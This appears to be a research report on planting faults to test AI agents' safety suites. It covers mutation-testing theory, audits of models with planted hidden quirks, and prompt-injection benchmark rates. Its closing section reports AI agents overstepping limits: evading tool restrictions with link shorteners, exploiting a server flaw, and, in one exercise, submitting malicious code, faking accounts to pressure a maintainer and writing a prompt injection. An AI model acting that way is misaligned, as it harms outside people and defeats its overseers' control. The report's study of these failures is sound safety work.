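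In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the quirk was still much easier to find with some methods than with others. One auditing tool, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in models trained directly, and 16.3 percent of the time in fresh models that had learned it from the outputs of a planted one. The researchers recommend that benchmarks use several planting methods and report how strongly each model shows its quirk.

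Planting a behavior in a model can also fail, just as planting a fault in an agent can. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 AuditBench models from a smaller set built on Qwen3-14B. Only seven clearly showed their documented behavior under criteria fixed in advance. An auditor who doesn't find the behavior in one of the other six may be describing the model accurately.

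Kane and colleagues tried a different kind of audit on the seven models. They trained each model on blatant examples of a behavior related to the hidden one, letting only a small fraction of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behavior faster than one that doesn't. When 10 to 20 percent of the trainable weights could change, this test clearly separated all seven from the unmodified model. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behavior, but does need to suspect the right kind of behavior. The researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

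Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They trained it on hundreds of models with known planted behaviors and attached it to the 56 AuditBench models, where it produced at least one correct description for 50. An auditor with this tool succeeded in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for their own best tool, so the true lead may be very small. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviors carries over to those that arise naturally.

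AuditBench's success rate has another weakness. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behavior, so an auditor that always reports one is not penalized. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that included the unmodified Llama model and let the auditor answer that there was no quirk. When the instructions forbade the model from denying that it had a goal, the auditor rarely gave that answer, even for the unmodified model. An auditing benchmark therefore needs clean models, just as the shop needs to test unmodified copies of its refund agent.

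## Whether catching single faults means catching combined ones

Most of the scores in the previous section come from agents with one planted fault each, but a real agent can have several at once. For example, an update might delete the refund agent's approval rule and also break its order lookup. Mutation testers expect a suite that catches each fault alone to catch the pair as well. This expectation is called the coupling effect, and it is usually correct for ordinary programs. But it doesn't cover faults that do harm only in combination, which an agent with several safeguards can easily have.

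### Two claims with one name

Budd and colleagues described the coupling effect as the idea that tests that catch a small set of simple mutants should also catch a larger set of programs. In *On Mutation*, Acree (1980) expected this to be true statistically, but not without exception. DeMillo and colleagues, in the summary of their 1978 paper, also claimed the effect only "in many cases".

The general coupling effect is about the complicated faults that programmers make. Whether planted faults can stand in for those is a separate question with its own evidence. The mutation coupling effect is only about combinations of planted changes, which makes it much easier to check, because a program can generate the combinations. Testers call a mutant with one change first-order, one with two changes second-order, and any with more than one higher-order.

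### Experiments with pairs of faults

*The Coupling Effect* (Offutt, 1989) examined whether the coupling effect is real, and Offutt published a fuller investigation in 1992. *A Mutation Testing Tool for Java Programs* (Bybro, 2003) reports the 1992 result for a program that classifies triangles. The program had 951 first-order mutants. Offutt built a set of tests that killed all of them, apart from any equivalent ones, and ran the same tests on 350,982 second-order mutants. Only ten, about 0.003 percent, survived. Such tests also killed about 99 percent of sampled third-order mutants.

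Offutt concluded that a tester who looks for simple faults is also testing for complicated ones. The figures support this for combinations of mutants, but they don't rule out exceptions. Liu's notes on Offutt's *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect* describe the coupling effect as "probabilistic rather than absolute", because one can construct complex faults that escape detection. Bybro adds that nobody knew whether higher-order mutants resemble the complicated faults found in real software.

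The classic claim is also of little use to anyone with an imperfect suite, because it covers only suites that catch every simple fault. *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017) drops this restriction. It proposes that a test that detects a fault in isolation will, with a high probability κ, still detect it when other faults are present. This version is more relevant to the refund shop, whose best suite so far caught three of four planted faults.

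The study measured κ on 25 Java libraries from the Apache Commons project. It undid past code changes one at a time, kept each reversal that made at least one test fail, and combined these reversals at random into 1,126 pairs. The estimated κ was above 0.99, and every pair failed at least one of the tests that had caught its two reversals separately.

The rule that two faults are at least as easy to catch as one had some exceptions. In 56 pairs, or 5 percent, fewer tests caught the pair than caught one or other of its members. Two of these pairs were "strongly subsuming", a term from research on higher-order mutants meaning that every test that caught the pair also caught each fault alone. Such pairs are valuable to a tester because one test that catches the pair is enough to cover both faults.

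The experiment could not have found the most dangerous kind of exception, a pair of changes that each go unnoticed on their own, because Gopinath and colleagues discarded every reversal that made no test fail.

### Why one fault seldom hides another

The theory behind these results treats a program as two stages. The first stage, g, turns an input x into an intermediate value, and the second, h, turns that value into the output h(g(x)). Suppose a fault changes the first stage to g′, and a test on input x catches it because h(g′(x)) differs from h(g(x)). Now a second fault changes h to h′. The test misses the pair only if the second fault happens to restore the right answer:

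h′(g′(x)) = h(g(x))

If the second stage has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, there are nᵐ ways it could behave. The equation fixes its output for one input, which leaves nᵐ⁻¹. If every way of behaving is equally likely, then

chance that the second fault hides the first = nᵐ⁻¹ / nᵐ = 1/n

and κ is 1 − 1/n. Kim Wah had reached the same figure earlier, but only for programs whose stages all have the same set of possible inputs and outputs.

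In the refund agent, the order lookup could be the first stage and the payment tool the second. If the lookup doubles the price and the payment tool halves it, the customer gets the right amount and the test passes. With 100,000 possible amounts, a random second fault would cancel the first one time in 100,000. But if the test distinguishes only "safe" from "unsafe", n is 2 and the formula gives a one in two chance of cancellation.

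That figure is probably too pessimistic. Real faults are not random, and a faulty second stage usually agrees with the correct one on most inputs. If it agrees on the altered value g′(x), the test still catches the first fault. Gopinath and colleagues make this argument and offer their experiment as support.

Still, one kind of masking is easy to produce in an agent. Suppose a copy of the refund agent has no approval rule, and its refund tool also returns an error every time. The copy can't make an unapproved payment, so the safety checker passes it. The completion checker would fail it because nobody got a refund, so the suite would kill the copy. But the missing rule would become dangerous once the shop repaired the tool. The shop should therefore rerun the whole safety suite after the repair.

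Wah also found that removing tests from a suite makes masking more likely. Wah recommends guarding against combinations of n faults with n tests that each detect n − 1 of them, rather than n tests that each detect one. A team that keeps exactly one test per fault would get the same mutation score from fewer runs, but a single masked fault could then escape.

The theory leaves out faults that cannot be separated into stages. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a line that swaps two values, x and y. One change makes both values x, another makes both y, and the two changes together leave the values where they started. The combined fault does something that neither change does alone, so they count it as a new single fault. The definition is reasonable, but it means the high value of κ does not cover such cases.

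### Two safeguards against the same refund

Faults can be harmful only together even when they aren't entangled like this. Suppose a fraudster asks for a $900 refund. The harness blocks any refund above $100 without a manager's approval, and the payment service also caps refunds at $100 unless they carry the manager's code.

| Version of the agent | Honest refund of $60 | Fraudulent refund of $900 |
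|---|---|---|
| Original | Paid | Blocked |
| Approval rule removed | Paid | Blocked by the cap |
| Cap removed | Paid | Blocked by the approval rule |
| Both removed | Paid | Paid |

Removing either safeguard alone changes no payment, so both mutants look equivalent to the original program and are excluded from the mutation score. If the suite kills all the other mutants, it scores 100 percent.

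The suite would also score 100 percent without the $900 test, so the score gives the shop no reason to write or keep that test. But only a suite that includes it can detect the loss of both safeguards. A suite can therefore score perfectly on single faults and still miss the combined one.

This example also shows a weakness in the theory, because the two safeguards separate into stages. Gopinath and colleagues argue that two separable faults cannot together cause a failure on an input that neither fault affects on its own. They reason that if the first fault does not affect the input, the first stage must have passed on the same value as before. In the shop, however, removing the approval rule does change what the first stage passes on, since the request goes to the payment service when it should have stopped. The final result is the same only because the cap hides the change.

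Careful developers build overlapping safeguards on purpose. The shop did this at the start by stating the approval rule in the agent's instructions and also enforcing it in the harness. Developers learn less from single mutants about any one safeguard as the safeguards get better at covering for each other.

Both safeguards could fail for the same reason, such as a mistake in a settings file they share, or they could fail months apart. If the cap stopped working in March, the approval rule would still prevent wrong refunds, so nobody would have a reason to check the cap until someone deleted the rule in June.

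Better records solve part of this. With the approval rule removed, the payment service receives a $900 request and refuses it, so a checker that reads the service's log can kill that mutant. The log does not help with the other mutant, because the approval rule stops the request before it reaches the payment service, where the cap has been removed. To test the cap, the shop has to turn off the approval rule or send a request straight to the service.

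### AgentAssay's theorem

Bhardwaj offers what looks like a mathematical answer for agents. The lower bound introduced earlier says that a suite with mutation score τ will detect a regression with probability at least

τ(1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

where δ is the size of the regression's effect on behavior and δ₀ is the average effect of one planted fault. With a score of 0.9 and a regression as large as the average planted fault, this is

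0.9 × (1 − e⁻¹) = 0.9 × 0.632 = 0.57

A regression three times as large gives 0.86. However large the regression, the bound never exceeds the mutation score.

The proof, in the paper's appendix, has four steps:

1. The regression is equivalent to a chain of L faults of the planted kinds, and their separate effects add up to at least δ.
2. The suite misses the regression only if it misses every fault in the chain.
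3. It misses each one with probability at most 1 − τ. If these misses are independent, it misses them all with probability at most (1 − τ)ᴸ.
4. The chain has at least δ/δ₀ faults, so the suite detects the regression with probability at least 1 − (1 − τ)^(δ/δ₀). Two further inequalities reduce this to the published bound.

Bhardwaj acknowledges that the first step is an assumption and calls it the coupling effect. The second step also assumes coupling, because it assumes that a test that catches a fault alone will catch it in the chain. The theorem therefore shows what would follow if coupling held for agents, but it can't be evidence that coupling does hold.

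The exponential term lowers the bound only because the formula was simplified, not because combined faults are harder to catch. In the example, the fourth step gives 0.90 before the last two inequalities and 0.57 after them. If the first two steps hold, and at least one fault in the chain is as easy to catch as a typical planted one, the chance of detection is already at least τ. The published bound is lower than τ and adds no information about combined faults.

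The first step doesn't hold for the two safeguards. Removing either the approval rule or the cap alone has no effect on payments, so the separate effects add up to zero, but removing both causes a $900 loss. The third step also applies only to faults that are not equivalent, and under the heuristic described earlier, both of these would be presumed equivalent.

A regression can also involve a kind of fault that no operator introduces. Bhardwaj defines an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a model and orchestration logic, the code that controls the order of steps. The paper's operators change prompts, tools, models and the context given to the model, but none changes the orchestration logic. Suppose an update makes the harness repeat any payment that doesn't get a reply within ten seconds. If the payment service is slow, a customer owed a $60 refund for a cracked kettle could receive $120.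 A suite could kill every mutant from all 12 operators without including any test with a slow payment service.

Bhardwaj's corollary about suites with perfect scores requires the operators to be "complete", meaning that every sufficiently large change in behavior includes at least one kind of fault that the operators plant. The main theorem needs much the same condition, because its first step builds the whole regression out of those faults. A team could add operators for orchestration, such as the redirected hand-offs in Kahani and Bagherzadeh's study, but it could not know when the list was complete.

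### Interactions in tests of agents

*AgentS4D* shows how strongly the parts of a risk can interact. The table gives the share of runs that were unsafe, counting safe runs only if they had evidence of contact or an explicit defense.

| Strategy | External skill | Tool service | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six strategies | 86.5% | 62.3% | 24.2 |
| Covert embedding | 98.7% | 46.5% | 52.1 |
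| Encoding-based obfuscation | 94.0% | 40.6% | 53.4 |

For these two strategies, the gap is more than twice the overall gap. If strategy and entry point acted separately, it would be about the same in every row. A difference remains when the target harm is also the same. For covert attempts at unauthorized access, the rate was 100 percent through skills and 46.5 percent through tool services.

This comparison has a serious weakness because the variants came from different office tasks. The benchmark has no variants that share a task, strategy and harm and differ only in whether the risk came through a skill or a tool service. It also has only 30 tool-service variants across all six strategies, an average of five per strategy, so some of the gap could come from a few unusual tasks.

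Even a well-matched comparison would not test the coupling effect, because each variant has one risk in one place, and its strategy and entry point are two features of that risk. The results give the shop a reason not to assume that an agent that resisted covert text from a tool service can also resist it in a skill, but the shop can't learn from them what happens when a hostile skill and a hostile tool service are present together.

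VERA comes closer. As described earlier, attacks succeeded in 90.6 percent of runs with hostile user messages alone and 93.9 percent when tool results were altered as well. Whether the two channels reinforce each other depends on the missing success rate, p, for altered tool results alone. If the channels worked independently, the combined rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.906)(1 − p)

If the two channels act independently, their combined success rate is 0.939 when p, the success rate of altered tool results alone, is about 0.35. If the actual rate for altered tool results alone was lower, the two channels together succeeded more often than independence predicts. If it was higher, the channels partly duplicated or obstructed each other. The 3.3-point rise is consistent with all these explanations.

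The coupling effect is also weaker evidence about combined risks than it may seem, because it concerns whether tests detect faulty programs. A tester who plants two risks usually wants to know whether an agent that resists each one alone will also resist both together, and it might not. In the earlier example of the hostile receipt and the false note, the receipt supplies a request and the note supplies an apparent approval, so the refund agent could ignore each one alone and still pay when it meets both.

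### Choosing which combinations to test

The obvious way to find out is to plant two faults at once. Bhardwaj recommends designing operators that can be combined into realistic compound changes, but testing every combination soon becomes expensive. The table assumes that the shop has 30 agent mutants and runs each version three times on 50 tests. The costs per run are Bhardwaj's earlier figures for a short run and for a complex one on a leading model.

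| Faults per copy | Copies of the agent | Runs | Cost at $0.03 a run | Cost at $5 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 4,500 | $135 | $22,500 |
| Two | 435 | 65,250 | $1,958 | $326,250 |
| Three | 4,060 | 609,000 | $18,270 | $3,045,000 |
| Twelve selected pairs | 12 | 1,800 | $54 | $9,000 |

Teams can afford to test all pairs of faults if their agent is cheap to run, but most teams with an expensive agent will have to select which pairs to test. Testing more copies also creates more chances of a false kill, so keeping the same confidence in each result raises the cost further.

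The first pairs to test are safeguards that prevent the same harm. The shop can list every rule, permission and block that could stop a fraudulent refund, and test each one with the others turned off. Five safeguards can be turned on and off in 32 ways, but six copies of the agent are enough, one with each safeguard working alone and one with none. The copy with none should make the bad payment, which confirms that the test can expose the harm. Each of the other five should block it. This shortcut assumes that a safeguard that works alone still works when the others are on, so the shop should also run the complete agent.

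*Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* (2021) argues that one fault is unlikely to mask, or hide, another unless the two places in the program depend on each other, and that masking is more likely the more often a value passes between them. In the paper's example, a change on line 2 always affects line 3, but affects line 5 only when another variable is even. A fault on line 3 is therefore more likely than one on line 5 to hide a fault on line 2. In the shop, the order lookup supplies an amount to the payment tool on every refund, so testing faults in those two together is a higher priority than testing a faulty lookup with a missing instruction to be polite.

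Selection matters even more for combined risks in the task. AgentS4D's grid has 54 combinations of strategy and harm for each of its six entry points. Pairing each combination with every combination from the other entry points would give 43,740 pairs for a single seed task. If the shop chose one realistic risk for each entry point, it would need only 22 versions of the task: one with no risk, six with one risk each, and 15 with two. At 30 runs each, that is 660 runs per agent. The single-risk versions are essential because without them, an unsafe run with two risks present could have been caused by either one alone.

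## How well planted faults have stood in for real ones in software

Experiments with pairs of planted faults only show how planted faults behave together. The refund shop also needs to know whether a suite that catches a deleted approval rule would catch the mistakes its staff will actually make. Since the 1990s, software researchers have collected real bugs and checked whether tests that catch planted faults also catch the real ones. In ordinary programs they often do, but the connection is weaker than some early results suggested, and it is weaker still in trained models.

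### Matching averages on one program

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) used eight C programs. Only Space, a 5,905-line program from the European Space Agency, had real faults, 38 of which had been found during testing and use. Engineers had planted the faults in the other seven by hand. For each program, Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests and compared the share of mutants each suite killed with the share of faults it caught.

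On Space, the suites killed an average of 75 percent of the mutants and caught a similar share of the real faults, 77 percent. On the other seven programs, they caught fewer of the faults that engineers had planted by hand than of the mutants, by 6 to 34 percentage points. This is probably because the hand-planted faults were unusually hard to detect. The researchers who first assembled them had discarded any fault that 350 or more tests detected. A single test caught the average real fault in Space 14 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for the average hand-planted fault.

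The refund shop could make the same mistake if it wrote its agent mutants by hand. Faults that are harder to catch than real ones would make its test suite look worse than it is, and easier ones would make it look better.

The match on Space is also of limited use because it holds for averages over thousands of suites. Individual suites caught from 53 to 97 percent of the real faults, while their mutation scores stayed between 65 and 82 percent. According to *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018), Namin and Kakarla studied the same program and faults in 2011 and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection.

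### Bugs that no mutant matched

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real bugs from five Java programs with 321,000 lines of code. Developers had fixed each bug and added or strengthened a test that exposed it, so the researchers could compare the old test suite with the same suite plus that test. If that test also killed a mutant that the old suite had missed, they counted the bug as coupled to that mutant.

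By this definition, 73 percent of the bugs were coupled to at least one of about 230,000 mutants. The mutation score was also more sensitive than line coverage. In 258 of 480 comparisons, the new test did not increase line coverage, but the mutation score still rose in 153 of those (59 percent).

Just and colleagues examined the other 95 bugs by hand.

| Why no mutant matched | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
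| An existing operator was too weak | 25 | Two inputs of the same type are in the wrong order |
| An operator was missing | 7 | The programmer forgot to call a function that makes text safe to display |
| No suitable operator was apparent | 63 | The algorithm is wrong and needs rewriting |

Of the 63 bugs in the last row, 37 involved a wrong algorithm and seven came from unnecessary code. Mutation operators make small changes to existing code, so they are poorly suited to imitating a wrong algorithm. In the shop, a tester can easily plant a wrong approval limit, but it is much harder to plant the mistake of a manager who never realized that several small refunds on one order could add up to a large one.

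The 73 percent figure shows only that a test written for the bug would often kill an extra mutant. A programmer trying to kill that mutant might still have written a test that misses the bug. When the new test ran no new lines, it killed only two extra mutants on average, so a tester who runs a small sample of mutants could easily miss the relevant ones.

The bugs were not a random sample either. The researchers started with 1,179 candidate fixes and kept only bugs they could reproduce with an automated test and separate from other changes. A bug that shows up once in a thousand runs would probably not have qualified.

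### How suite size can create a correlation

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites and found that those with higher mutation scores were more likely to catch real bugs. But the suites differed in size, and a larger suite usually kills more mutants and catches more bugs simply because it has more tests.

Suppose the refund shop has 200 suites and one real fault.

| Number of suites | Tests in each | Mutation score | Suites that catch the real fault |
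|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40% | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 40 |

The correlation between the mutation score and catching the fault is 0.58 across all 200 suites, but zero among suites of the same size. A ten-test suite catches the fault 20 percent of the time whether it scores 40 or 50 percent, and a 50-test suite catches it 80 percent of the time whether it scores 80 or 90 percent.

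Papadakis and colleagues studied bugs in real programs: 231 of the Java bugs that Just and colleagues had collected and 68 bugs from four C programs. When test suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and bug detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

But even when the correlation across all suites is weak, the suites with the highest mutation scores can be much better at catching bugs. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring tenth of suites with random suites of the same size. The top-scoring suites were more likely to catch the bug, by an average of 46 percentage points in C and 11 in Java. These averages cover only the 59 C bugs and 138 Java bugs for which the improvement was statistically significant. For the other 93 Java bugs, they found no clear evidence that a high score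 helped.

Chekam and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2017 with 61 real bugs from four C projects. The chance of catching a bug began to rise significantly only once the mutation score was fairly high. If the same is true for agents, raising the refund suite's score from 30 to 40 percent may achieve little, even though the last improvements are valuable. But the shop can't take an exact target from C programs, because a score depends on which mutants the tester plants.

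One reason for the weak correlation is that most mutants have little to do with any particular bug. Papadakis and colleagues measured this with the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that fail because of a mutant with those that fail because of a bug:

similarity = tests that fail on both / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the bug)

If a mutant makes four tests fail, a bug makes nine fail, and three tests are in both groups, their similarity is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. For half of the bugs, the most similar mutant had a similarity of at least 0.9. Only about 1 percent of all mutants were above 0.5, but a mutation score gives every mutant the same weight.

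Not everyone agrees that researchers should hold suite size constant. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that size is not a confounding variable, and they treat it as a covariate instead. A tester who tries to kill more mutants usually writes more tests, so some of the benefit of mutation testing comes from the larger suite. Holding size constant is right for a team that can run only 50 tests and wants the best 50, but it is less appropriate for a team deciding whether to write new tests for the mutants that survived.

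### Why Google shows developers surviving mutants

Google uses mutation testing in this second way. During code review, its system shows developers some of the mutants that their tests failed to kill, and developers can respond by writing a test. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) covers almost 17 million mutants in 760,000 code changes. The system showed developers about 2 million of those mutants.

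At first, developers judged 85 percent of the mutants they saw to be unproductive. Killing such a mutant can even make a test suite worse, because the new test may check how the program currently works rather than what it is supposed to do. For example, a mutant might change the refund agent's reply from "We're sorry about the kettle" to "We apologize for the kettle". A test that required the exact original wording would kill the mutant, but it would also fail whenever someone improved the wording.

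A target score would reward the shop for writing that test. Google has another reason not to use one. *Sentinel* (2021) explains that a mutation score is supposed to reflect all possible mutants, but Google's system makes at most one for each line that the tests run. It also uses developers' past feedback to leave out mutants they are unlikely to find useful. A score based on this selection is less meaningful, though the list of mutants is more helpful.

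*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović et al., 2021) examined whether mutants could have helped prevent critical bugs at Google. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, in a 2025 paper on deep learning discussed below, summarize it as showing that tests written to kill mutants also detect real bugs in Google's production systems. This is stronger evidence for mutation testing than a correlation between scores, because it concerns real bugs in code Google used. The benefit still depends on a developer seeing the right mutant and writing a good test for it.

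The refund shop should adopt the practice rather than set a target. If a copy of the agent without the approval rule passes every test, someone should ask what request would expose the missing rule, but no one needs to act if the copy that passes only has politer instructions.

### Operators learned from real bugs

Real bugs rarely look exactly like standard mutants. Petrović and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a typical bug changes more code than a standard mutation operator does. Engineers have therefore tried to learn operators from past mistakes. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes how engineers at Facebook semi-automatically learned both the operators and the kinds of code where each one applies. It cites earlier work showing that "wild-caught" mutants, based on changes in real projects, can capture faults that traditional operators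 cannot.

Language models can also write mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which model-written mutants had a real-fault detection rate 1.8 times that of rule-based ones. On this evidence, model-written mutants resemble real bugs more closely, though more of them failed to compile and more were duplicates.

The method Wang and colleagues use to avoid duplicate mutants was also meant to make mutants more realistic. It takes its examples from 130,000 past bug fixes. Wang and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods on 1,991 real Java bugs.

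| Method | Examples of real bugs the model receives | Bugs detected | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMorpheus | None | 32% | 0.10 |
| LLMut | The same few every time | 58% | 0.26 |
| Wang and colleagues | Ones that resemble the code | 93% | 0.38 |

The similarity column is the better guide to realism. It shows the Ochiai coefficient, averaged over all the mutants for each bug. The "bugs detected" column shows whether tests that expose a bug also kill mutants, and a crude mutant that makes every test fail would pass that check. Just and colleagues required their new test to kill a mutant that the old suite had missed, which is a harder standard, so the 93 percent is not comparable with their 73 percent. At an average similarity of 0.38, a typical mutant is also still far from the bug. But the method that used the most relevant real bugs did best on both measures, which supports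 learning operators from past mistakes.

Kiele and colleagues gave five language models a short Python program and its tests, and asked for a subtle bug that those tests would miss. They then used a larger, hidden set of tests to check whether the bug was real.

| Source of the mutant | Verified bugs, first benchmark | Verified bugs, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model that saw the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
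| Model that did not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

These percentages are the share of mutants that passed the original tests but failed at least one hidden test. They show that the models are very good at finding gaps in a test suite, though the programs were small and had few tests, about eight each in one benchmark and three in the other. They are not evidence that programmers make such mistakes. The shop also couldn't use these mutants to calculate a mutation score, because it would be selecting mutants that its suite missed, and the suite would score zero however good it was.

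Security bugs need separate evidence, because ordinary tests may never try what an attacker would. The Java and C studies above do not give separate results for them. A missing permission check should be easy to imitate by deleting a line of code, and Just and colleagues found that deleted statements were among the mutants most often coupled to real bugs. A protocol that trusts the wrong person is more like the wrong algorithms that no mutation operator matched. The overall rate of 73 percent could therefore be too high or too low for security bugs. Du and Mathur sensibly took their faults from a database of known vulnerabilities, but their experiment did not compare planted faults with real ones.

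### Faults planted in trained models

A neural network makes decisions using a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than a separate line of code for each decision. A training program adjusts the weights using examples. A tester can plant a fault in the examples or the training program and then retrain the network, or change the weights of a trained network. DeepMutation, a system from 2018, could plant faults in both ways.

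DeepCrime, which followed in 2021, plants faults before training. Its developers derived 35 operators from problems reported on Stack Overflow and GitHub and from interviews with experts, and they built 24 of them. One removes some of the training data, and another changes the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step.

Panichella and Liem objected in the same year that it is unclear what mutating a trained model tests. The objection is strongest for changes to the weights. A programmer might type `>=` instead of `>`, but programmers don't write the weights by hand, so a network with shuffled weights does not represent a programmer's mistake. The competent programmer hypothesis can apply to the training program, which somebody wrote, but it is hard to see how it could apply directly to the weights.

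Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested whether the distinction matters. They collected 86 real faults, 67 in programs and 19 in data, and compared them with DeepCrime's mutants and with mutants that a successor to DeepMutation made by changing trained networks. They trained each version five times to allow for random variation. They then used two measures:

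- **Coupling strength** is the chance that an input that kills the mutant also exposes the real fault.
- **Overlap** is the share of inputs that expose both, out of all the inputs that expose at least one of them.

Faults planted before training were more realistic. They had the highest typical coupling strength for 56 of the 86 real faults and the highest typical overlap for 64, although Ahmed and colleagues counted ties as wins for these faults. The advantage was statistically significant on both measures. Planting faults before training also takes longer, because every mutant needs a new round of training. Earlier studies found that changing a trained network was about 60 to 150 times faster.

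Most of the operators that act before training had a median coupling strength above 0.5, but an unrelated mutant can reach about 0.5 by chance. Suppose a real fault makes a network misclassify 500 of 1,000 images, and an unrelated mutant makes it misclassify 100 at random. About 50 of those 100 will be among the 500, which gives a coupling strength of about 0.5. The overlap is only 50 of the 550 images misclassified under either fault, or about 0.09. In the experiment, the median overlap for these operators was between about 0.15 and 0.25, so even mutants planted before training resembled the real faults only slightly.

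The results from Ahmed and colleagues partly answer Panichella and Liem. Mutants made by changing the training process imitate real mistakes better than those made by changing the weights, so it is clearer what the training mutants represent. But the study compared individual mutants with individual faults. It did not test whether image sets with higher mutation scores catch more real faults, which someone choosing a test set needs to know.

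The study also gives reasons to doubt that real training faults are small departures from a correct program. Many combine several problems, for example in the data, the network's design and the training settings, whereas DeepCrime changes one thing at a time. Mutants were especially poor matches for data faults, with overlaps consistently below 0.4.

For seven of the 86 faults, both measures were close to zero for most mutants. In one case, the original and the faulty network both classified every test image correctly, so accuracy could not reveal the fault. Ahmed and colleagues sometimes solved this by measuring the network's loss, a finer measure of error that can change when accuracy doesn't, but in other cases the loss did not vary either.

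### Whether an agent meets the same conditions

Planted faults have been most useful when the operators resembled real mistakes, the program was already nearly correct, and the tests gave exact verdicts. Only some parts of the refund agent meet these conditions.

If the shop keeps a record of real mistakes, it can base operators on them. Suppose one employee typed $1,000 instead of $100 in the instructions, and another gave the enquiries agent access to the refund tool. Each mistake suggests an operator that the shop can apply to other limits or other tools. This is safer than inventing faults, because some of the faults Luong and Sanyal invented misstated the underlying rules. But deployed agents sometimes fail when nobody has made an identifiable change, and those failures don't suggest an operator so directly.

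Reproducing old mistakes may also be difficult. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could reproduce only about 3 percent of the deep-learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow. An agent adds further obstacles, because its behavior varies between runs and the model's supplier may have withdrawn the version that failed.

Some parts of the agent are more likely to be nearly correct than others. The code that blocks unapproved refunds is an ordinary program, and a careful shop can expect it to be right apart from small errors. The written instructions may be nearly correct too, but the model does not always follow them, and there is no similar reason to assume that a small change would make its behavior safe. In *AgentS4D*, at least 46 percent of runs were unsafe for every combination of model and harness. Those variants were designed to cause trouble, but failures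 that common are more like the wrong algorithms in the Java study than like a mistyped comparison sign.

A program can check refunds exactly against the ledger and the approval log. Those records aren't enough to determine whether a reply misled a customer, so the shop needs a person or a model to judge that, and neither can do so exactly.

The evidence from ordinary software therefore applies best to the harness code, the permissions and the tools, provided the harm leaves a clear record. It applies less well to the instructions, and there is little basis for applying it to the model's judgment.

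The shop could test this on its own history using the method of Just and colleagues. For each mistake it has already fixed, it would take the test suite from before the mistake was discovered and make a second version that adds a test exposing the mistake. It would then run both suites several times on mutants of the corrected agent. If the added test reliably kills a mutant that the old suite missed, the mistake is coupled to that mutant.

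A small company would learn only a little this way. If seven of its ten past mistakes were coupled to mutants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from 40 to 89 percent. That range includes both 50 percent and the 73 percent found in Java programs, so several companies would need to pool their records to get a useful answer.

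## Whether risk-injected variants reveal the failures agents show in use

The refund shop has made too few mistakes to learn much from, but in 2026 AI developers and government testers published detailed accounts of agents failing when nobody had planted a risk. These natural failures are the ones a safety suite most needs to predict, and few of them began with anything like a hostile paragraph in an email.

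### Obstacles instead of attackers

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unsafe action by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal.

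The cases it describes in detail came from ordinary work such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). In most of them, Claude could not finish the job as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

A more serious incident happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, which had open internet access and some of their safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to Claude Mythos 5, which did 43 of the 122 runs.

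*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the worst run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The agent also wrote a prompt injection aimed at other people's AI coding assistants, so it was the attacker in this case.

Nobody had designed the exercise to provoke this. The security news site Cyber Daily reports that UK AISI had misconfigured the exercise so that it had no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive ideas. UK AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to avoid social engineering (manipulating people).

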